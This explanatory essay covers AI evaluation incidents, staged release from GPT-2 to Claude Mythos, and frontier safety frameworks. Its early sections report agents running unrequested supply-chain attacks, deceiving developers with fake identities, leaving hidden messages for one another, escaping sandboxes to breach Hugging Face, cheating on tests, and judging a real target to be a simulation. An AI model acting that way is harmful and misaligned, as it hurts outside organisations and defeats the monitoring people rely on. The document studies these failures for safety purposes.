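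Alignment tests check whether a model takes harmful actions that nobody requested. Two such tests of GPT-6 Astra gave opposite results on whether it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, OpenAI simulated tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that monitoring raised 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard.

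Before Astra's public release, AISI gave it a hacking exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. The internet in the test was simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

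The two results are compatible because one test covered everyday programming and the other covered hacking with the blocks removed. OpenAI's test is more relevant to a company that wants help with its website, while AISI's is a concern for one that wants an agent to probe its security. Astra often requested permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

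### Comparing people with and without a model

A model can score well on biology questions and still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether models help novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to have access to only the web.

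The participants attempted five tasks that represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no other instructions for the laboratory work, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the web group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. Chance easily explains this difference, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

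The smaller results mostly favour the models. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the web group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of the model group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Models may therefore have made no difference, or even slightly reduced the chance of success, but they are unlikely to have tripled it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

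The trial didn't test what experts could do with a model, or what novices could do with a model from late 2026. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Even so, the trial is a good reason to be cautious about the UK government's claim in December 2025 that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. The trial is too small to refute that claim, but the government's announcement gave no figures for it.

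### Tests that did harm

Switching safeguards off led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve an answer. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal store.

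OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but the agents left one another messages in the software store. They also exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the scoring also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

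OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Agents began leaving messages in the store on 12 May, during training, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May. After the store crashed on 4 July, security staff rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. A misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the models connected to the internet, so they hadn't needed to escape from anything. The models had been told that they had no internet access.

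In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real company and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic thinks its newer models may respond better, but admits that three incidents in different settings can't establish this.

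AISI disclosed an incident of its own in August. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but it hadn't told them exactly how they could use it. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised mainly by the lack of network controls, and thought the attacks themselves were "entirely unsurprising" with internet access on and the classifiers off. His criticism of AISI's precautions is reasonable, but the test did show that these models would attack real targets without being told to.

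### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run 300 independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can rule out a failure rate above about 1% at 95% confidence, because fewer than one in twenty such tests would be clean at a higher rate. They can't rule out 1% itself, which would produce 100,000 failures over 10 million uses. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials.

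The six break-ins at Anthropic were about one in every 23,500 runs, so a sample of 300 runs would have had roughly a 1.3% chance of containing any of them. OpenAI's simulation was large enough to catch some rare failures. It produced 34 flags for Astra, or about one in every 1,600 tasks. If real work resembled the simulation, 10 million tasks would produce about 6,300 serious flags.

These calculations hold only if the trials are independent, which they rarely are. Four of Anthropic's six break-ins came from one scenario with an unlucky company name. If 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the scenario alone decides whether the model fails, the testers effectively have 30 trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%. OpenAI's agents were even less independent, because one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did.

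Test conditions may also differ from normal use. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The company found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. A high rate in a test without them may therefore greatly overstate the danger to customers. But tests can understate the danger from deliberate misuse, because attackers search for requests that work and then repeat them.

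### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a test. AISI called this the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that detects a simulation might behave unusually well because it is being tested, or attack more freely because nothing in the simulation is real.

In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package while acting against a real target. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems correctly showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment.

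Hiding a test from a capable model is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had run an agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to conceal where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who was operating it.

Models also cheat, which can make a capability score too high. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and that when asked about it afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. A model that reaches an answer by a forbidden shortcut may not have the skill the task was meant to measure, so testers have to read records of what it did as well as score its answers.

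Anthropic is trying to find out what its models had worked out during the July incidents. It reruns the models with particular details of the environment changed to see whether their behaviour changes, and examines their internal activity with interpretability methods. At the end of August it still couldn't say how far the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

### What outside testers can see

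Outside testers can find faults that a developer has missed or would rather not publicise. They sometimes get more access than the public, as AISI did when it tested Astra without its classifiers before release. But they usually depend on the developer for the model and the records.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the previous eight weeks, when the company missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of those weeks, though that account is fairly unflattering.

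Anthropic proposed a broader review of its incidents, in which METR would see every transcript and could run the models. At the end of August, the review was still only planned. Commercial testers face a further difficulty because they rely on developers for business as well as access. Irregular, whose environment had let Claude reach the internet, also tested Astra, and in its report it thanked OpenAI for the company's commitment to testing and security. AISI's results have the advantage of coming from a body that doesn't sell tests to developers, though this doesn't mean Irregular's are wrong.

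### What changed in testing

Both companies paused some of their work after the incidents and changed how they run dangerous tests. OpenAI is moving agents into more isolated sandboxes. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight of this incident, so it might do worse on a new kind of misbehaviour.

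Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules:

- Keep the internet off by default, and check before each evaluation that it is off.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins.
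- Confirm that each task has a solution, since agents tend to look elsewhere when they can't finish one.
- State limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access.
- Monitor the model's reasoning and actions, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

The last two rules would probably have helped in the July incidents. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies when someone has left the model connected by mistake, but a model falsely told that it has no connection has a reason to treat real systems as fake.

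AISI has also tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, according to SecurityBrief UK. Limiting internet access makes tests less realistic. Human attackers can download tools and look things up, so an offline test may understate what a model could do. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. When the faulty router setting gave the models more access than AISI had planned, they could reach more of the simulation but nothing outside it.

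## Staged release

Tests can miss rare faults, so some developers release a model in stages and treat each stage as a further test. They widen access a little, check how people used the model, and then decide whether to widen it again. They can widen access in four ways, separately or together.

| What widens | Example | What the developer can learn | Can it go back a step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 during 2019, smallest first | What people do with a weaker version | No, once people have downloaded the weights |
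| Users | OpenAI admitted customers to GPT-3's API from a waiting list | What a small group does with the full model | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Features | OpenAI let DALL-E 2 users edit photographs of real faces only after improving its filters | Whether the safeguards cope with existing uses | Yes, by switching the feature off |
| Volume of use | Microsoft capped Bing's chats at five exchanges, then raised the cap | Whether faults grow with heavier use | Yes, by lowering the cap |

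A staged release without a check between steps is only a slow launch. A company that admits 10,000 customers a day because its servers can't handle more is widening access in steps, but nothing those customers do will change its plan. A real check requires that someone look for harm between steps and that the developer be prepared to stop the next step if the results are bad enough.

Solaiman describes staged release as taking place over a predetermined period, with developers researching harms and monitoring for abuse between stages. She says this research usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A timetable set in advance is therefore useful only if the developer is willing to delay a stage when the research takes longer than planned.

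### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI worried in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released only the smallest version and withheld the training data and training code.

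At that point, OpenAI had no public plan to release the rest and had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI provided alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and the two largest models for selected partners |
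| August | 774 million | 50% | A report, and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would build something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, and that releasing it would therefore add little risk.

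Four universities studied the models between release steps. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure doesn't describe the model's average output. OpenAI said in August that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

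Researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small gain between the two largest models as a reason to release the full model in November.

The detection results were less reassuring. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. To see why 95% is too low, suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. With 99.9% accuracy, that share would fall to about 9%.

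The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that any had. OpenAI found some online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had gone beyond discussion. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions, which is harder to spot.

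### Other people's GPT-2s

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no funding, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his version on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, but he changed his mind.

*OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes how two master's students at Brown University, who had never built a language model, trained one the same size as GPT-2 by adapting code from a similar project called Grover. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried, and they published its weights in August, more than two months before OpenAI published its own.

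Graduate students at Brown University had to rebuild the training data that OpenAI had withheld. People were still downloading their dataset close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to the university's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### Publicity, or a block on research?

VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, called the partial release a publicity stunt. IEEE Spectrum quoted the researcher Zachary Lipton, who thought the technology was unremarkable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before it let outside researchers study it. EFF also complained that OpenAI had listed general dangers instead of publishing a proper risk assessment.

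Lipton's complaint is the weakest of these. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* cites the LAMBADA test, in which a model must predict a word from a long passage. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, and a person scores 1 or 2. The previous best model scored 99 and GPT-2 scored 8.6, so the advance was real. The complaint about journalists is much stronger, since giving the press early access brings attention and very little safety. But OpenAI also spent nine months on studies, some of which made its own detector look inadequate, and it had no need to do that if it wanted only headlines.

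Other critics thought the caution did harm. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own text. OpenAI's results partly support him, because its detector did better when trained on text from larger models. But OpenAI had published around 250,000 samples for each model and setting in May, so outsiders could train a detector without the weights. They couldn't fine-tune the full model and test a detector on its output.

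In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. This argument works fairly well for fake news but badly for spam, which remains a nuisance even when people know it exists. Zhang also asked OpenAI to commit to a release date, which would have reassured researchers but left OpenAI no room to change its plan after a bad result.

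Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended staged release as practice for models that would matter more. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. The approach had some influence. Hugging Face and the researchers behind Grover also held back their largest models that year, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator.

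### GPT-3 and the waiting list

OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, by gradually widening the group of users rather than releasing larger and larger models. In June 2020 it opened an API to a small group of customers, who could use the largest model from the start, and invited everyone else to join a waiting list. OpenAI no longer needed to hold back a size because nobody was getting the weights. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

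This gave OpenAI three controls that it had lacked with GPT-2:

- Monitoring: customers' requests passed through OpenAI's servers, so it could look for abuse directly. With GPT-2 it had to search the internet for signs of misuse.
- Rate limits: a spammer with an account could send only so many requests before hitting a cap, while one with downloaded weights could generate text for as long as the hardware lasted.
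- Withdrawal: OpenAI could close one customer's account without affecting the others.

Offering a model through an API also lets the developer fix problems with it after release. OpenAI used requests from API customers to help train InstructGPT, then made the InstructGPT models the default for all API customers in January 2022. Some developers now offer a model through an API for a while before they publish its weights, for much the same reasons.

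The arrangement also suited OpenAI commercially, since it charged for every request, but it left outside researchers dependent on the company they were studying. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors might expect to lose early access if they publicised embarrassing outputs. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, which would also bring in a wider range of users.

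### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because the model was good at breaking into computer systems. Willison quotes the launch statement, in which Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to less careful developers. Anthropic wanted to give software companies time to prepare.

Anthropic gave members of a programme called Project Glasswing access to the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. Members were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code and in software that many others depend on. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits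 and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Before the programme began, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That is roughly 180 a day, and confirming, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic's own count doesn't include how many had been fixed.

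Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, it wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which it had not yet built. As far as it knew, no other developer had built them either.

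A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the company had at first considered the model too dangerous to release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how fast the company had moved. Fable 5's safeguards passed some sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. VKTR explains that vetted organisations could use the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

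A notice dated 12 June in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announces that the company was suspending access to both models. The US government had ordered the suspension under its export controls. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 in late November, and Fable 5.2 was the same model with safeguards for wider use.

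GPT-2's staged release ended with the full model available to everyone. Mythos looks more like a permanent split, with a safeguarded version for the public and one without those safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities in a similar way.

### Who gets the head start

Restricted access favours the firms that the developer picks. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products, and their smaller competitors did not have access to the model. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic. None of this proves favouritism, and it would be hard to secure the world's software without the companies that write so much of it. But Anthropic chose the partners itself, and the choice would have been easier to trust if a neutral board of the kind proposed in 2021 had made it. However, such a board might have taken weeks to agree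 on a list when the work was urgent.

Organisations outside the programme also worry about being left exposed. They mostly run the same software as everyone else, so when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a small hospital can benefit without using the model. But the hospital has to install the fix, and until it does, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong. Other organisations' patches also don't help with software that the hospital commissioned for itself.

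In 2019 OpenAI compared its caution in releasing GPT-2 to responsible disclosure, the practice of keeping a software flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it. EFF called the comparison useless, because fake news has no maker who can issue a patch and waiting would not reduce the risk. The comparison does apply to Mythos Preview, because the makers of the affected software can fix the flaws, and each fix makes the model a little less dangerous to release.

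The better criticism is that the programme was too small. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, and the programme's roughly 200 partners are at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic has released a scanning product that uses its public models, and it offers trusted security teams the tools that its partners used. The programme's original budget also looks lopsided, with 25 times as much for running the model as for donations. Partners use the model to write patches, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who still have to check whether each report is right.

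### What staging takes for granted

A staged release protects people only if several things are true:

- Early users behave much like later ones.
- Harms appear before the next step.
- The developer will stop if they do.
- Nobody can get an equivalent model elsewhere in the meantime.

Anyone could download the small GPT-2, so its early users were probably much like its later ones. But the model changed between releases, and OpenAI had to assume that a small version's behaviour would predict a larger one's. Cornell's credibility scores suggest that it did, at least for persuasive text, since scores rose with each increase in size and the last rise was small. The assumption is riskier for abilities that appear only above a certain size, because testing the smaller versions would not reveal them.

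Unlike the public, Mythos Preview's early users were all large organisations with security departments and a contract to protect. Two months of their work showed how well the model finds flaws, but very little about how hard strangers would try to get round Fable 5's safeguards, which the early users' version didn't have. A neutral board choosing the early users wouldn't solve this, because it would be unlikely to admit criminal gangs either. Anthropic had to rely on red-teaming to assess the risk of misuse.

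A staged release reveals harms in time only if someone can see them. OpenAI watched for misuse of GPT-2 for nine months, but it could not see what people did with downloaded copies, and its detector was unreliable. If there had been five spam campaigns using GPT-2 and OpenAI had a 10% chance of noticing each one, the probability of missing all five would have been 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Finding nothing was therefore weak evidence that nothing had happened. GPT-2's poor writing is a better reason to think that it did little harm.

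Anthropic could see far more because Mythos Preview ran on servers where the company could monitor use. But records help only if someone reads them, and Anthropic did not learn that its models had broken into three organisations during testing until it reviewed old runs in July. An attack may also come long after the step that made it possible, for instance if someone copies a list of unpatched flaws and waits to use it.

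In August 2019, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change its release plans. Neither gave it cause to change them, so its willingness to stop was never tested. But OpenAI hadn't said beforehand how large a rise in credibility would be too large. The 0.19-point rise it found could have supported either releasing or withholding the next model, and without a limit set in advance, it was easy to treat the result as grounds for release. By November, OpenAI was also citing completion of the staged-release experiment as a reason to release the final model.

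To its credit, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back at some cost in sales. It is harder to explain why, a week after saying that the safeguards didn't exist, the company released a model that relied on them. It may have been close to finishing them. It also expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which was a reason to hurry. Three days after the release, the government ordered a halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued for making that power routine. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Under such a law, staging would depend less on the developer's willingness to stop.

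GPT-2's release does worst on the criterion of whether an equivalent model is available. OpenAI knew from the start that others could reproduce the model and hoped only to limit how many did so early on. This gave it about six months before the Brown students published their version. The cost of copying GPT-2 then kept falling. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had also worked at OpenAI, later reproduced the model in a day on eight rented chips.

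OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos Preview in British tests of network attacks. But GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers behind safeguards, so attackers couldn't use it as freely as the Brown students' model. Anthropic's plan depended on when attackers would get an equally capable model without safeguards. If Anthropic's forecast was right, defenders had until sometime between December 2026 and June 2027, and they already had more than 10,000 serious flaws to work through.

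## How test results become a decision to release, restrict or withhold

OpenAI measured how credible people found GPT-2's text without first deciding how large a rise in credibility would stop the release. Many leading developers now try to settle such questions in advance in a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy. METR, a research group, introduced the idea in 2023, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether frameworks are worth having, but its comparison consists largely of the companies' own words.

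A typical framework has five steps:

1. The developer describes a route to severe harm, such as a novice using the model to make a known virus.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that route becomes realistic.
3. It tests whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If the model has, the developer adds safeguards against misuse and protects the weights against theft.
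5. Someone in the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough and signs off the release.

In December 2025, nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, nine said when they would halt a release, and eight said when they would halt development.

### What counts as reaching a threshold

Most thresholds are described in words that leave a lot of room for interpretation. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. In the Boston laboratory trial, the best estimate was that models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. It is unclear from OpenAI's definition whether that increase is meaningful, so two honest people could read the same trial and disagree about whether the model reaches High.

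METR notes that xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, rely heavily on scores in standard tests. A score is harder to dispute than a threshold described in words, but a developer can pick a test that has little to do with the danger or train a model to do badly on it. Microsoft defends its verbal thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. That seems right for now, provided that someone outside the company can see how it applied them.

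The threshold also needs a baseline. Suppose each new model makes a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single release looks alarming, but after five releases the novice is about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. To account for this, OpenAI compares each model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so a company cannot justify a dangerous model by showing that it is only slightly more dangerous than last year's.

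### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's policy of February 2026 with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions that METR examined.

| | Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
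| What reaching one leads to | Safeguards, and a published report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Safeguards, and an internal review before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal review councils |
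| Exception for rivals | No duty to delay without a significant lead | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May make its own protections depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

At all three companies, the people who approve a release work for the company that wants to sell the model. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse management's decision, but its members may hesitate to do so because most of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 lost their seats.

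Requiring someone to sign off on a release still helps, because it leaves a record. Under a safety framework, someone has to say that the model is safe enough, and journalists or a court can later ask that person why. When Google's staff warned that Bard wasn't ready, nobody had to explain in writing why the company launched it anyway.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI published its current exception on 15 April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which says that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

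The reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. If criminals can get the same help from a rival that refuses nothing, OpenAI's strict filters mostly inconvenience honest users. Gary Marcus, who had criticised the Bing launch, replied that OpenAI was admitting its safety promises weren't fixed, and warned of a race to the bottom.

The conditions answer some of that complaint, since outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used the clause. But being "more protective than the rival" is easy when the rival does almost nothing. If one company blocks 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could drop from 95% to 50% and still satisfy that condition, and a third company with a similar clause could then lower its protection too. Only the condition about overall risk would stop them, and each company judges for itself whether it meets that condition.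 The clause also fits awkwardly with the 2021 baseline, because OpenAI considers its rivals when deciding how much protection a dangerous model requires but not when deciding whether the model is dangerous.

Anthropic's change went further. When it announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now commits to delaying a dangerous model only while it believes it has a "significant lead" over its competitors. Instead of the old pledge, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

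Anthropic gave several reasons:

- If careful companies stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.
- Tests often can't show clearly whether a model has reached a threshold.
- Some of the protections that the old policy would eventually have required, such as security that could stop a determined government, may be beyond any single company.

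Critics answered that gathering information about a danger doesn't stop a company from proceeding despite it. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* in February 2026 that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alarms people.

The old pledge was weaker than its reputation. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitment. The pledge's main strength was that breaking or rewriting a clear promise causes a company some embarrassment. A promise to stop only when far ahead is much easier to keep. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and he has estimated the usual gap between American developers at no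 more than a few months. On that estimate, the condition for a compulsory delay may hardly ever be met.

All three exceptions allow a company to do less if the others do less, so the policies are weakest when competition is most intense, which is when people would most like to rely on them.

### Claude Opus 5.5: released with safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 after judging that it had reached the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one. The lower threshold concerns known weapons. Version 3.0 of the company's policy reserves the higher one for help with new weapons, which could do far more damage. In the earlier version that METR quotes, a model reached the comparable lower threshold if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It reached the higher one if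 it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that has expert teams.

Reaching the lower threshold didn't count against releasing Opus 5.5, because it triggers safeguards that Anthropic already had. The company introduced them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

So the decision depended on the finding that Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher threshold, and as AISI's cyber ranges showed, a model's failure in a test is weaker evidence than a success. Nobody can run a real trial of whether a model helps a state build a new weapon, so testers use substitutes such as expert opinion and partial tasks. Anthropic's judgement may well be correct. If it was wrong, the safeguards against known weapons would still give some protection, but Anthropic designed them to stop amateurs, and a state programme could keep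 trying to get around them for much longer.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with abilities restricted

In early August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra's cyber abilities had reached the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

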